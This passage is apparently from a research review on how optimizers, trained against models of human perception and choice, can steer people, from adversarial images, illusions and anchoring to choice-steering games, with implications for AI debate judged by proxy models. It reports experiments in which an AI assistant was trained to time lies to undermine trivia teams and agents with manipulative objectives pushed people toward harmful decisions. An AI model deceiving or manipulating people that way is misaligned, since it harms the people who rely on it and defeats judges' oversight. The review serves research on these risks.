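The results of 2023 and 2026 are compatible because the searches selected for opposite things. Each network's score for "lion" may reflect some features that people also use and some quirks of its own. If so, a search that raises the score of one adversarially trained network can work largely through the shared features, which also affect people's answers. A search that must raise one network's score while keeping the other's low has to avoid those features, since they would move both scores together. It therefore relies mostly on quirks, which people do not respond to. An attacker needs only one change to the picture that produces the desired answer from both the guide and the victim, whereas agreement requires the two to give the same answers on all pictures, including those found by searching for a difference.

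The results may also differ because the networks were trained differently. All four networks in the 2026 study were trained against a cap on the change to each pixel value, while the networks that steered people best in 2023 were trained against a limit on the total change. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had found that networks trained with a per-value cap steered people much less well. Adversarial training also constrains a network only on images very close to its training photographs, and the generated images could be far from those. Among 17 other networks, those that withstood attacks better did not agree with people more.

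A guide model can be wrong about many images and still be good enough for someone who wants to influence people. Using a model to stand in for human judges is harder, because any optimizer trained against the model will be pushed toward the cases where it is wrong. The experiment covers only image classifiers and two-way choices, but the model that predicts human verdicts in debate would have the same problem.

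### Guides fitted to one person

The networks in the 2026 study did worst when the search targeted them individually. Reznik and colleagues raise the possibility, which Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015, that each person's visual system also has its own weaknesses. Experiments that look for images that affect many people would miss these individual weaknesses, and finding them would require a guide model of the particular person.

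Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, began with images of handwritten digits near the boundary between two categories, such as a shape that one network classified as a 3 and another as a 7. In a second version of the method, a single network had to assign the two digits equal probability. They used a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, to keep the shapes looking like handwriting. After excluding 154 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks, they had 116,715 answers to 19,943 images.

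For nearly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. People disagreed about more than half of the images, but each image had only about six viewers, so a single differing answer counted as disagreement and might have been accidental. The images also had no correct answer, since nobody had written the digits. The results show that the search can find shapes that people read differently, which is easier than making people misread a clear one.

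Wei and colleagues then adjusted their networks to the answers of individual participants. Training on everyone's answers had made the networks about 20 percentage points better at predicting people's choices, and training on one person's answers added about 5 more. The benefit was greatest for the most ambiguous images.

In a final experiment, 18 people each judged about 500 images, and the researchers fitted a network to each person's judgments. They then paired the participants and searched for new images that one member of a pair would read as one digit and the other as a different digit. Each pair saw about 180 of these images. The share of images on which the pair split between the two intended digits rose by about 3 percentage points over the first round. Among those images, the share on which each person chose the digit intended for them rather than for their partner rose by about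 12 points.

These gains are small, and the shapes were already ambiguous. A few hundred answers are also very little data for modeling a person. Still, the second search targeted differences between two particular people, and it more often moved their answers apart in the way the researchers had planned.

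## Illusions that persist after they are explained

Nobody told the participants in these image experiments how the pictures worked, and knowing might have protected them. Classic illusions can help test this, because textbooks have explained some of them for decades. Many still look just as wrong to people who can explain them. But people can learn to answer correctly about a figure that still looks wrong to them.

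### Two figures that still look wrong

The Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer devised in 1889, consists of two lines of equal length. One has arrowheads at its ends, with fins that fold back along the line. The other, whose fins spread outward, looks longer.

The psychologist Richard Gregory championed a well-known explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the visual system treats the fins as signs of depth. Outward fins resemble the far corner of a room, and arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building. If two edges cover the same length on the retina, the farther one must be longer. Correcting for distance is normally useful. When a friend walks from two metres away to four, their image on the retina halves in height, but they don't seem to shrink. In the drawing both lines are equally far away, so the correction produces an error. The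 explanation is disputed, partly because the illusion also works when the fins are replaced with circles, which don't look like corners. A rival account is that the visual system blends each line with the shapes attached to it, which would usually give a fair estimate of a whole object's size.

The checker shadow illusion, which the vision scientist Edward Adelson published in 1995, shows a cylinder casting a shadow over a checkerboard. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it are the same grey in the image, yet the one in the shadow looks much lighter. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on it and what share it reflects. If 100 units of light fall on a dark square that reflects 20%, and 40 units fall on a light square that reflects 50%, both send 20 units to the eye. To tell the squares apart, the visual system has to estimate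 the lighting from other evidence, such as the soft edge of the shadow and the squares nearby, and allow for it. This is why a white page still looks white when a shadow crosses it. Viewers of Adelson's figure correctly see that the scene contains a light square in shadow, and misjudge only the grey on the page.

*What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?* supports the idea that such errors are by-products of a useful ability. It describes artificial networks trained to judge how much light surfaces reflect and tested on figures in which people see identical patches as different. As the networks improved at the task during training, their illusions grew stronger. A perceiver without these illusions might therefore be worse at judging real surfaces.

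A ruler shows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, and a sheet of paper with two holes shows that the squares are the same shade. But these checks change only what the viewer believes. The fins and the shadow are still in the picture, and the visual system keeps responding to them.

### How far belief reaches into perception

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perceptual systems work quickly and automatically, with little access to the rest of what a person knows. He took the persistence of the Müller-Lyer illusion as evidence of this limited access. The limit is useful because an animal that saw only what it expected would miss unexpected dangers. In 1999, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the narrower claim that an early stage of vision is "cognitively impenetrable". He accepted that beliefs can direct attention before this stage and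 influence how people identify objects after it.

Critics reply that the brain has many feedback connections, and that in numerous experiments people's knowledge, wishes or moods seemed to change how things looked. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that these experiments had not established an effect on perception itself. For example, a person wearing a heavy backpack may call a hill steeper because they have guessed what the experimenter expects. Both sides can accept that reading about the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't make it disappear, but they disagree about how much of vision is closed to belief.

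### Missing a false premise

Illusions of judgment pose a different problem because the error is in the answer itself. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people say two, even if they know the ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson introduced this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be faulty, but those who knew the relevant facts still answered 52.3% of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong. The rate fell to 26.5% when participants instead judged statements that began with the wrong name. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion.

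People might notice the error and politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) tested this in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* by including "can't be answered" as an answer choice. Each participant got 40 questions, half of them with a false premise. In the first experiment, 98 students missed the false premise 49% of the time. In the second, 200 people online missed it 53% of the time. These participants also took a test of the relevant facts, and excluding questions whose facts they didn't know barely changed the result. Random guessing can't explain the errors either, because people chose an answer that was wrong for both Moses and Noah, such as "three" for the ark question, on fewer than one in 20 of the faulty questions.

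Offering students money for correct answers helped only a little. In two further experiments with 613 students, some gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 for each wrong one. Those playing for money missed an average of 7.8 of the 20 false premises, compared with 8.9 for the other students. Those playing for money also chose "don't know" more often, but they did not give significantly more correct answers overall, so the money seems to have made them more cautious without making them much better at spotting the errors.

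Speckmann and Unkelbach favour an explanation called partial matching, in which people compare a question with what they remember and answer once enough of it fits. Moses, unlike Nixon, fits a question about the Bible. The habit helps people follow a conversation even though speakers often make slips.

All these participants knew that some questions were faulty, but not which ones, and the correct option was on the screen every time. Unlike the Müller-Lyer lines, which still look unequal after the illusion is explained, the Moses question no longer misleads people once someone points out that the ark was Noah's. They may still miss a false premise in the next question.

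### Warnings about an arbitrary number

Anchoring can persist even after people are warned about its specific cause. In anchoring, a number someone has just considered pulls their estimate of an unrelated quantity toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974 with a wheel of fortune. People first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw low numbers gave lower estimates.

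Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested warnings on 408 students who said they knew little about the number of doctors in their town. Most of them copied down an ID number between 1928 and 1935, said whether it was higher or lower than the number of doctors in the local phone book, and then estimated the number of doctors. A control group that received no ID number estimated 219 on average.

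Several groups read a warning that a number in their heads could influence their answers, and were asked to avoid this. Before comparing the ID number with the number of doctors, three groups learned that large numbers push estimates up. They averaged 487, 501 and 539. Another group read the false warning that large numbers push estimates down, and averaged 641. Every group with an ID number gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, whatever the warning said and whenever it came. The ID number fits the definition of an exploit because it more than doubled the estimates and had nothing to do with doctors.

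The warnings had some effect. Students warned of the correct direction gave lower estimates than those warned of the wrong one. Another group gave estimates averaging 745 before the warning. When allowed to revise them afterward, they lowered them significantly, but not enough.

Wilson and colleagues argue that to correct a bias, people must know its size as well as its direction. A student who learns that the ID number has raised their estimate can't tell whether to subtract 50 or 500. Many students also doubted that they needed to subtract anything. The warnings did more to convince them that the number affected other people than that it affected them. Those who reported no effect on their own answers gave an average estimate of 365, well above the control group's.

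Knowledge protected people from anchoring better than warnings did. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, students who said they knew how many countries belonged to the United Nations were not anchored by the number 1,930, while less knowledgeable students were. Offering a prize for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, although that experiment had only 58 participants.

*When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* argues that warnings can help when people supply the starting number themselves. Someone estimating vodka's freezing point might start from water's and adjust downward, and a warning can prompt them to adjust further. The evidence for this came from only 48 participants. Warnings did not help when the experimenter supplied the number, as an adversary normally would.

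### Appearance and verdict

Someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees them as unequal but correctly says that they are equal. When only a person's judgment matters, an illusion can therefore be harmless once the person knows about it, even if it still looks convincing. The same may be true of the perturbed photographs if viewers know that someone has altered them.

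Knowing about an illusion helps only if people recognise the case at hand and have another way to reach the answer. People who know the Müller-Lyer illusion can still misjudge the length of a shelf if nothing prompts them to measure it. Similarly, people can know about the Moses illusion and still fail to notice an instance of it. Magicians can fool audiences who expect a trick but don't know where it will come. In the anchoring experiment, the students knew which number to distrust but had nothing to put in its place. Counting the doctors in the phone book would have given them the answer, just as measuring the lines does in the Müller-Lyer illusion.

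### Searching for new illusions by machine

Most work on illusions and neural networks has started from figures that people had already invented. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, used Rotating Snakes, a still pattern of coloured rings that most people see as turning. They trained a network called PredNet to predict the next frame of videos that visitors to Disney World had recorded with cameras on their caps. When they gave it 20 identical frames of the pattern, the next frames it predicted showed the rings turning in the direction people report. It predicted almost no rotation for a control pattern that doesn't seem to move. Watanabe and colleagues tested no people and were not looking for new illusions.

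PredNet matched human vision less closely than it first appeared to. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, trained ten new copies of PredNet on the same videos from different random starting points. The copies varied widely in whether they reproduced the Rotating Snakes illusion. None predicted rotation for a greyscale version, which people do see rotating, and training on greyscale video did not help.

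PredNet could still help find images that affect people. Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, built an optimizer that generated ring patterns, measured the motion PredNet predicted for each, and bred new patterns from the best. In March 2025 they showed ten images to 293 people. Rotating Snakes produced by far the strongest motion. Two evolved greyscale patterns that PredNet predicted would rotate came next, ahead of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, a human design from 1979. The median rating for the evolved colour patterns was zero, though about a third of participants saw some motion in them. The colour patterns had passed the same score threshold as the greyscale ones, so a high score did not reliably predict that people would see motion.

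The search also depended on human judgment. Sinapayen and Watanabe found their scoring rule by trial and error, after earlier rules produced images in which neither they nor the people they asked informally saw any motion. Some of the images the search produced closely resembled existing illusions, including a version of Fraser-Wilcox.

*The Art of Deception* (2024) reports new examples of a familiar kind of illusion, involving brightness and colour, in realistic images. The study found that diffusion models contain shifts in brightness and colour similar to those people experience, and used this similarity to generate the images. Experiments confirmed that the images fooled people.

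There are still few good guide models for illusory motion. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten motion-detection models on Rotating Snakes while simulating the small eye movements that help people see the illusion. Nearly all detected real rotation, but only one, whose design draws on human vision, partly reproduced the illusory rotation. Even that model often predicted the wrong direction for red and green versions. The comparison used only earlier human data.

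None of these studies found a new kind of illusion, but their searches were so narrow that they were unlikely to. Sinapayen and Watanabe fixed the layout as concentric rings, similar to Rotating Snakes, and rewarded only predicted motion. Their optimizer could find rings that seem to move more strongly, but it could not detect any other effect.

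## Opponents trained on models of human choice

An optimizer that interacts with the same person repeatedly can adapt each input to what that person has just done. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used this to extend adversarial search from images to decisions. They trained programs that steered people's choices in three simple games. Their guide model learned from records of people playing, whereas most of the image searches used guide models trained without human responses.

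### Building the opponent

Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a recurrent network to predict each person's next choice, using records of people playing each game without an adversary. A recurrent network keeps an internal state and updates it at every step, so its predictions can depend on the whole game so far. After each choice, the network received the person's choice, what they had earned and what was on the screen, and computed a probability for each possible next choice. The training penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person made, so a probability of 0.8 gave a penalty of 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 gave a penalty of 2.3. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had earlier used such networks to study the choices of people with unipolar or bipolar depression.

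The researchers then froze the guide model and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to play against it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different outputs, receives numerical scores and comes to favour the outputs that lead to the highest total. The adversary scored when the guide made the choices the researchers wanted. Because its goal was the highest total over the whole game, it could learn to accept a lower score early for a larger gain later. This training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with human players.

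Finally, new people played against the trained adversary. In two of the three games, the guide model kept running, but only to update its internal state from the person's real choices. The adversary used that state to select the next input.

### How equal rewards can favour one option

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the first game. A player chooses between two options 100 times. After each choice, the player learns whether it earned a reward, but not what the other option held. Before each choice, the adversary places a reward behind one option, both or neither. The adversary tries to make the player choose one of the options, the target, as often as possible, but must place exactly 25 rewards behind each option over the 100 trials.

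A shortened game with ten trials and three rewards on each side shows why timing matters. Suppose the target is on the left, and the player starts there and changes sides after two misses in a row.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on left | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Reward on right | – | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
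| Player chooses | left | left | left | left | left | right | right | left | left | left |
| Player wins | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | – | – |

The player chooses left eight times and collects all three rewards there, but gets none of the three on the right because each comes just after a win on the left, when this player is certain to stay. Different timing can make the same player favor the right. If the rewards on the right come on trials 3, 5 and 7 and those on the left on trials 4, 6 and 8, the player misses twice on the left, switches, and chooses right seven times.

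Real players don't follow such a simple rule, so the adversary depends on the guide model's predictions. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the guide on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who earned one cent per reward. These players chose the target on 70% of trials. The researchers compared this with the 50% expected if people treat equally rewarded options equally, rather than with the result of a control group given randomly timed rewards. A habit of clicking on one side could distort that baseline slightly, but it is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference.

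The adversary reached 76.4% in simulated games against the guide model, so about three quarters of its advantage over an even split carried over to people. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the guide was trained on data from a different group of players.

### Reading the strategy afterwards

Dezfouli and colleagues examined simulated games to find out what the adversary was doing. In one, the adversary rewarded the target on every trial at first, then only occasionally, which saved rewards for later. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other option's rewards on trials when they would go unclaimed. If the player chose the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated player tended to try the other option, find no reward and return to the target on the next trial. The adversary placed a reward on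 the other option on that next trial.

These descriptions are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by building an opponent that used only the tactics they identified. They also did not determine how the tactics relate to known cognitive biases.

They did show that the strategy was specific to human players. They had also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard model in which a player keeps a running estimate of each option's payoff and usually picks the higher one. That adversary achieved 73.4% against Q-learning but only 58.1% against the guide model of human players, while the adversary trained for humans achieved 55.2% against Q-learning. Dan and Loewenstein had found a similar dependence in simulations with reward schedules fixed in advance. A schedule tuned on the correct model of the player produced a 64% preference for the target, and one tuned on the wrong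 model produced 53%. Putting the target's rewards first and the other option's last produced 55%, so tuning a schedule on a poor guide model can be worse than using a rule of thumb.

People can also design a strong strategy for this game without a guide model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that its hand-written algorithm, RaCaS, beat every other entry in Dan and Loewenstein's open competition. RaCaS rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, before making rewards more frequent again. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped. RaCaS put rewards on the other option only when the target also held one, or near the end. The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time.

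According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, the idea came from watching colleagues play earlier versions and hearing them repeatedly say they had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that a pattern people could follow would attract them even if it earned them nothing extra. They may be right, but the algorithm also hid the other option's rewards, and the competition did not separate the two effects.

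RaCaS and the trained adversary had nearly identical results, although in different studies. Machine search therefore did not clearly improve on what people could devise for this game. But it reached a similar result without anyone supplying the idea, which could matter more in settings where nobody has a good idea.

It is also debatable whether the players made a mistake. Those who settled on the target drew a reasonable conclusion from the rewards they had seen, and were wrong only about the rewards they hadn't seen. The cost was small. Under RaCaS, people who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average and the rest earned 24.6, a difference of about three cents.

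### Provoking errors and building trust

The second game tests whether people can withhold a response. On each of 350 trials, the player sees a shape and must press the space bar if it is the common one, but not if it is the rare one. Dezfouli and colleagues let the adversary control only the order of the shapes. It tried to cause as many errors as possible, but had to show the rare shape on 10% of the trials. Unlike the adversary in the first game, it received no information about the player's responses.

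The guide model learned from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary's sequences led 139 new players to make an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order. Both figures exclude people who made 32 errors or more. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the random version had made more errors on them. It did not bunch them together, perhaps because people can stay alert for a short stretch. The effect was small, at about two extra errors in 350 trials, but the adversary could change only the order of the shapes.

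In the third game, a trust game, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and sends some or all of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. One adversary was trained to earn as much as possible for itself, and another was trained to make the two players' final earnings as equal as possible.

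The data for the guide model came from 232 people who played with a trustee that repaid at random. Their investments generally rose after a generous repayment, so a selfish trustee had to repay enough to encourage investment while keeping enough to profit. With 209 new players, the selfish adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee had. The fair adversary, with 155 players, ended with a significantly smaller gap between its earnings and the players' than either of the other two trustees.

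The selfish adversary repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When an early investment was very low, it returned up to 75% to encourage a larger one. The fair adversary also began by building trust, because low investments would leave it behind. If the investor sends *x* units, the investor keeps 20 − *x* and the trustee receives 3*x*, so when *x* is below 5, the trustee earns less than the investor in that round even if it returns nothing. Repaying generously widens the gap at first, but it can raise later investments enough for the trustee to even out the totals.

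Neither strategy would surprise an experienced negotiator. The adversaries in these games mostly exploited familiar human habits in sensible ways, and the researchers could give a reasonable explanation of this behavior after examining the simulations.

### An assistant that chooses when to lie

In a later experiment, reported in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three university students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered individually, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided points among the three students and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. The students saw the correct answer at the end of every round.

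For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, an adversary decided whether it should answer correctly. When the assistant lied, it repeated the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, if that answer was wrong, so that the lie had the support of a trusted teammate.

To plan its lies, the adversary needed a model of how students would divide their points. Musaffar and colleagues compared two such models. One was a cognitive model based on a psychological theory in which trust depends on how often each teammate has been right and wrong. The other was a small neural network trained on data from earlier teams, which used each member's accuracy over the last five rounds. The network predicted the division of points more accurately.

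The learned model also produced the stronger attacker. The 13 teams facing it scored significantly lower than they had in the first ten rounds (p < 0.01), meaning a drop this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the attack had no effect. For the 12 teams facing the attacker with the cognitive model, the p-value was 0.12, but with so few teams, this does not show that the second attack was harmless. The difference between the two attackers was significant at the 0.05 level, but they also differed in their scoring rules and in how far ahead they planned, so the learned model may not account for the whole difference.

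The experiment also had no assistant that lied at random. Any assistant that gives more wrong answers may lower a team's score, so without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the timing of the lies. Students grew suspicious of the learned attacker and gave fewer and fewer points to the answers it supported, but they had already lost points by then. When Musaffar and colleagues gave several language models the same records and chat logs, the models also scored significantly lower in the attacked rounds, so replacing the students with models would not have solved the problem.

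### Better predictors as guide models

Researchers are building more accurate models of human choice. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (2025), LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues used an algorithm to search for equations that describe how people learn from rewards, instead of assuming the usual linear update. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in psychology experiments. They reported that it predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. An adversary could train against either kind of model, though neither project set out to steer people.

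A model that predicts choices better does not necessarily steer them better, as the recordings from monkeys showed. An adversary pushes a game into situations that seldom arise in normal play, where the guide model has little data. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small for this reason, with three to ten units each according to their supplement. If a design fails on people, they suggest retraining the guide model on the new responses and searching again. Developers of language models can do something similar by repeatedly collecting new human ratings and training on them.

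Conversational systems may not need a separate model of human choice to influence decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with AI agents. In the financial decisions, 62.3% of participants shifted towards harmful options with agents that had a manipulative objective, compared with 35.8% in the comparison group. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Agents that also used established psychological strategies were no more effective. These conversations are much closer to argument than clicking on squares is, but no optimizer had searched for the messages that worked best on a model of the participants.

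### From small games to arguments

In a news release from CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency, Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The procedure is the most general part of the work, and debate would use the same arrangement if a model trained on human verdicts judged most of the training rounds. In the first game, the adversary kept most of its simulated success when it played against new people.

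That transfer was easier in these games than it would be for arguments. In the first game, the adversary had only four moves per trial, and a network with ten units could learn useful patterns from a few hundred people's choices. A model of how people judge arguments would have to represent what the statements mean and what each judge already knows. The adversary also saw each player make up to 100 similar choices, while a judge may decide a question only once. Training on many judges could reveal habits they share but would reveal less about any one judge.

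Players in the first game also had no evidence except their own wins and misses. A judge can check a claim against other knowledge, as the people who knew the size of the United Nations did when an arbitrary number failed to anchor them. The trivia experiment allowed some checking of this kind, but its attacker could only choose between right and wrong answers, without giving reasons. Musaffar and colleagues expect the attack to be largely ineffective outside the laboratory, partly because their learned model needs prompt and accurate information about who was right, which real tasks often lack. But slow feedback would also make it harder for people to notice that an assistant was unreliable, so it would not always protect them.

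The adversary most closely resembles a debater in its control over evidence. In the first game, it told players nothing false and misled them only by arranging which rewards they would find. A debater can mislead a judge the same way by choosing which facts to mention. But nobody in the game could tell the player that both options held 25 rewards. In a debate, an opponent who knew this could say so in one sentence, giving the judge a reason to discount the pattern of wins.

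## Explanations and statements that feel understood

People judging whether an argument makes sense often have little to go on except a feeling of having understood it. Psychologists have tested how far people can trust this feeling. In some experiments, people rate how well they understand something and then have to explain it. In others, they rate statements or explanations that contain little or nothing to understand.

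### Explaining a zipper

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned from examples what shallow, partial and deep understanding meant on a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a can opener or a zipper. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

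People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items, by roughly one point in the original experiments. To see why, suppose someone rates their understanding of a zipper as a five, then writes that the slider presses the two rows of teeth together. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the teeth stay together after the slider passes or why the same slider can separate them.

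Most people who zip up a coat every morning have never needed a fuller explanation of how the zip works. Each tooth has a small bump on one face and a hollow on the other, and the two rows are offset by half a tooth. The slider contains a Y-shaped channel. The rows bend in the arms of the Y, which opens gaps between the teeth, so each tooth can slip between two from the opposite row. Where the arms meet, the rows straighten, the gaps close, and each bump sits in a neighbour's hollow. A sideways tug can't separate the teeth because no tooth has room to lift over the next one's bump. When the slider moves back down, the wedge between the arms bends the rows apart again, and the teeth come free one at a time.

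Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of devices and natural phenomena more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta) or the plots of films. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found a similar pattern in children, who overestimated their understanding of devices but not of procedures.

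One reason for the difference is that people get less feedback on their explanations. People who try to recall a capital either come up with a name or don't, and people who have cooked pasta know how it turned out. But people are rarely asked to explain how a zipper works, and it isn't obvious when an explanation is complete. Devices with visible parts may be especially misleading, because people can mistake seeing the mechanism for understanding it.

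Another reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they answer the easier question of how to use it, and that ordinary English encourages this. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker usually wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves.

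Some of the drop in ratings may reflect a general loss of confidence rather than gaps that people discover in their knowledge of the item. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports that explaining one thing, such as a zipper, also led people to lower their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. But people do have real gaps in their knowledge. For example, many people who draw a bicycle from memory loop the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

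Judges usually read or hear explanations that someone else has written, which may make the illusion worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people who have just watched an explanation seem especially likely to overestimate what they learned. They assume that if they can follow a description of what happens, they also understand why it happens. Researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices, so expertise may not remove it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophy paper, argues that scientists should take seriously the possibility that their own explanations create the illusion.

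### Explaining a policy

People may form strong opinions partly because they overestimate their understanding, in which case asking them to explain an issue might make them reconsider. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, asked people to explain in detail how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Afterwards, participants rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their preferences did not have this effect. A person can give reasons for supporting a carbon market without knowing how its permits would change what a power station does, so listing reasons may not expose gaps in their understanding.

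Later studies did not replicate the effect on people's positions. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated two of the original experiments with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but their positions stayed as extreme, and they favoured their own political side as much as before. FORRT, an open-science organisation that tracks replications, lists another failed replication, by Walker and colleagues (2023), in which positions were more extreme when people put their understanding into words.

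The drop in felt understanding is much better supported, because several other teams have also found it. People can discover that they don't understand the basis for a view and still hold the view as strongly as before, so a debater who exposes a judge's confusion can't count on changing the verdict.

### Random sentences rated as profound

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) started with sentences that had no intended meaning. They used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of something built to impress without concern for whether it is true. The sentences came from two websites that combine words at random. One uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a popular author on health and spirituality, and the other uses a list of profound-sounding words compiled by its creator.

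The results included "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". Their grammar implies that somebody was trying to communicate something, whereas the same words in scrambled order would look like a mistake.

In the first experiment, 279 students read ten such sentences, thought for a moment about what each might mean, and rated its profundity from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students averaged above 3, and only 18% averaged below 2.

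In a second experiment, 187 people rated ten of Chopra's real tweets slightly higher than random sentences, with averages of 2.77 and 2.46. People who rated one set highly also tended to rate the other highly, with a correlation of 0.88. Pennycook and colleagues deliberately picked vague tweets, so the result does not describe Chopra's writing in general.

The rating scale may have made people look more impressed than they were. Four of its five options are for sentences with at least some profundity, and someone clicking at random would average 3. The instructions also gave no hint that the sentences might be meaningless. But careless answering cannot explain most of the result, because mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" averaged only 1.44 on the same scale in the third experiment.

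People rated sentences written to mean something higher than random ones, but by less than one point on the scale. In the final experiment, with 232 people, motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" averaged 3.13, and random sentences averaged 2.29.

Students who found the random sentences more profound tended to score lower on a vocabulary test (a correlation of −0.37) and on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer (−0.33). They were also more inclined to take figurative statements literally (0.31) and to hold religious beliefs (0.27). In the final experiment, people who gave higher ratings also tended to believe more in the paranormal, conspiracies and alternative medicine. These correlations are too weak to identify who will find the sentences profound. The strongest, for vocabulary, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the students' ratings.

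People might give high ratings because they are generous towards every statement or because they fail to notice when a statement is empty. To separate the two, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the random sentences from their rating of the quotations. In the third experiment, people with a larger difference did somewhat better on a test of reasoning (a correlation of 0.23). In the fourth, the correlation was only 0.10 and not significant, although it was 0.19 among people who did not know who Chopra was. Good reasoners may be better at spotting empty statements, but the evidence is modest. General generosity explains some of the differences between people, since a few participants found even the mundane statements somewhat profound.

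### Finding meaning in a meaningless sentence

Craig Dalton objected in a 2016 commentary that a reader can find real meaning in a sentence even if nobody put it there. Someone who contemplates "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" might arrive at a worthwhile thought, much as people do with a Zen riddle. On this view, a reader who rates the sentence highly is describing their own experience and isn't necessarily mistaken.

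Pennycook and colleagues replied that a statement is bullshit because of how someone produced it, not how others interpret it. They agreed that some readers would find the sentences profound, as their original paper had assumed. They also presented further evidence against the idea that more reflective people are more inclined to find the sentences profound. One might expect that pattern if high ratings came from careful contemplation.

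The reply settles what to call the sentences, but Dalton's objection still matters for deciding whether they fooled anyone. Whether a sentence is profound can't be checked the way the number of doctors in a phone book can. Readers make no error if they value a thought that a random sentence prompted, but they are mistaken if they credit an author with an insight, because there was no author and no insight. The rating scale can't distinguish these two cases. A judge who rewards a debater for an empty sentence has made a mistake, whatever thoughts the words prompted.

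### What a search could add

The websites combined words at random, without searching for the sentences that would impress people most. The words themselves were somewhat selected, since Chopra's vocabulary already had an audience and the other list consisted of words that sounded profound to its author. The ratings therefore show what people will accept from sentences that were not optimized to fool them.

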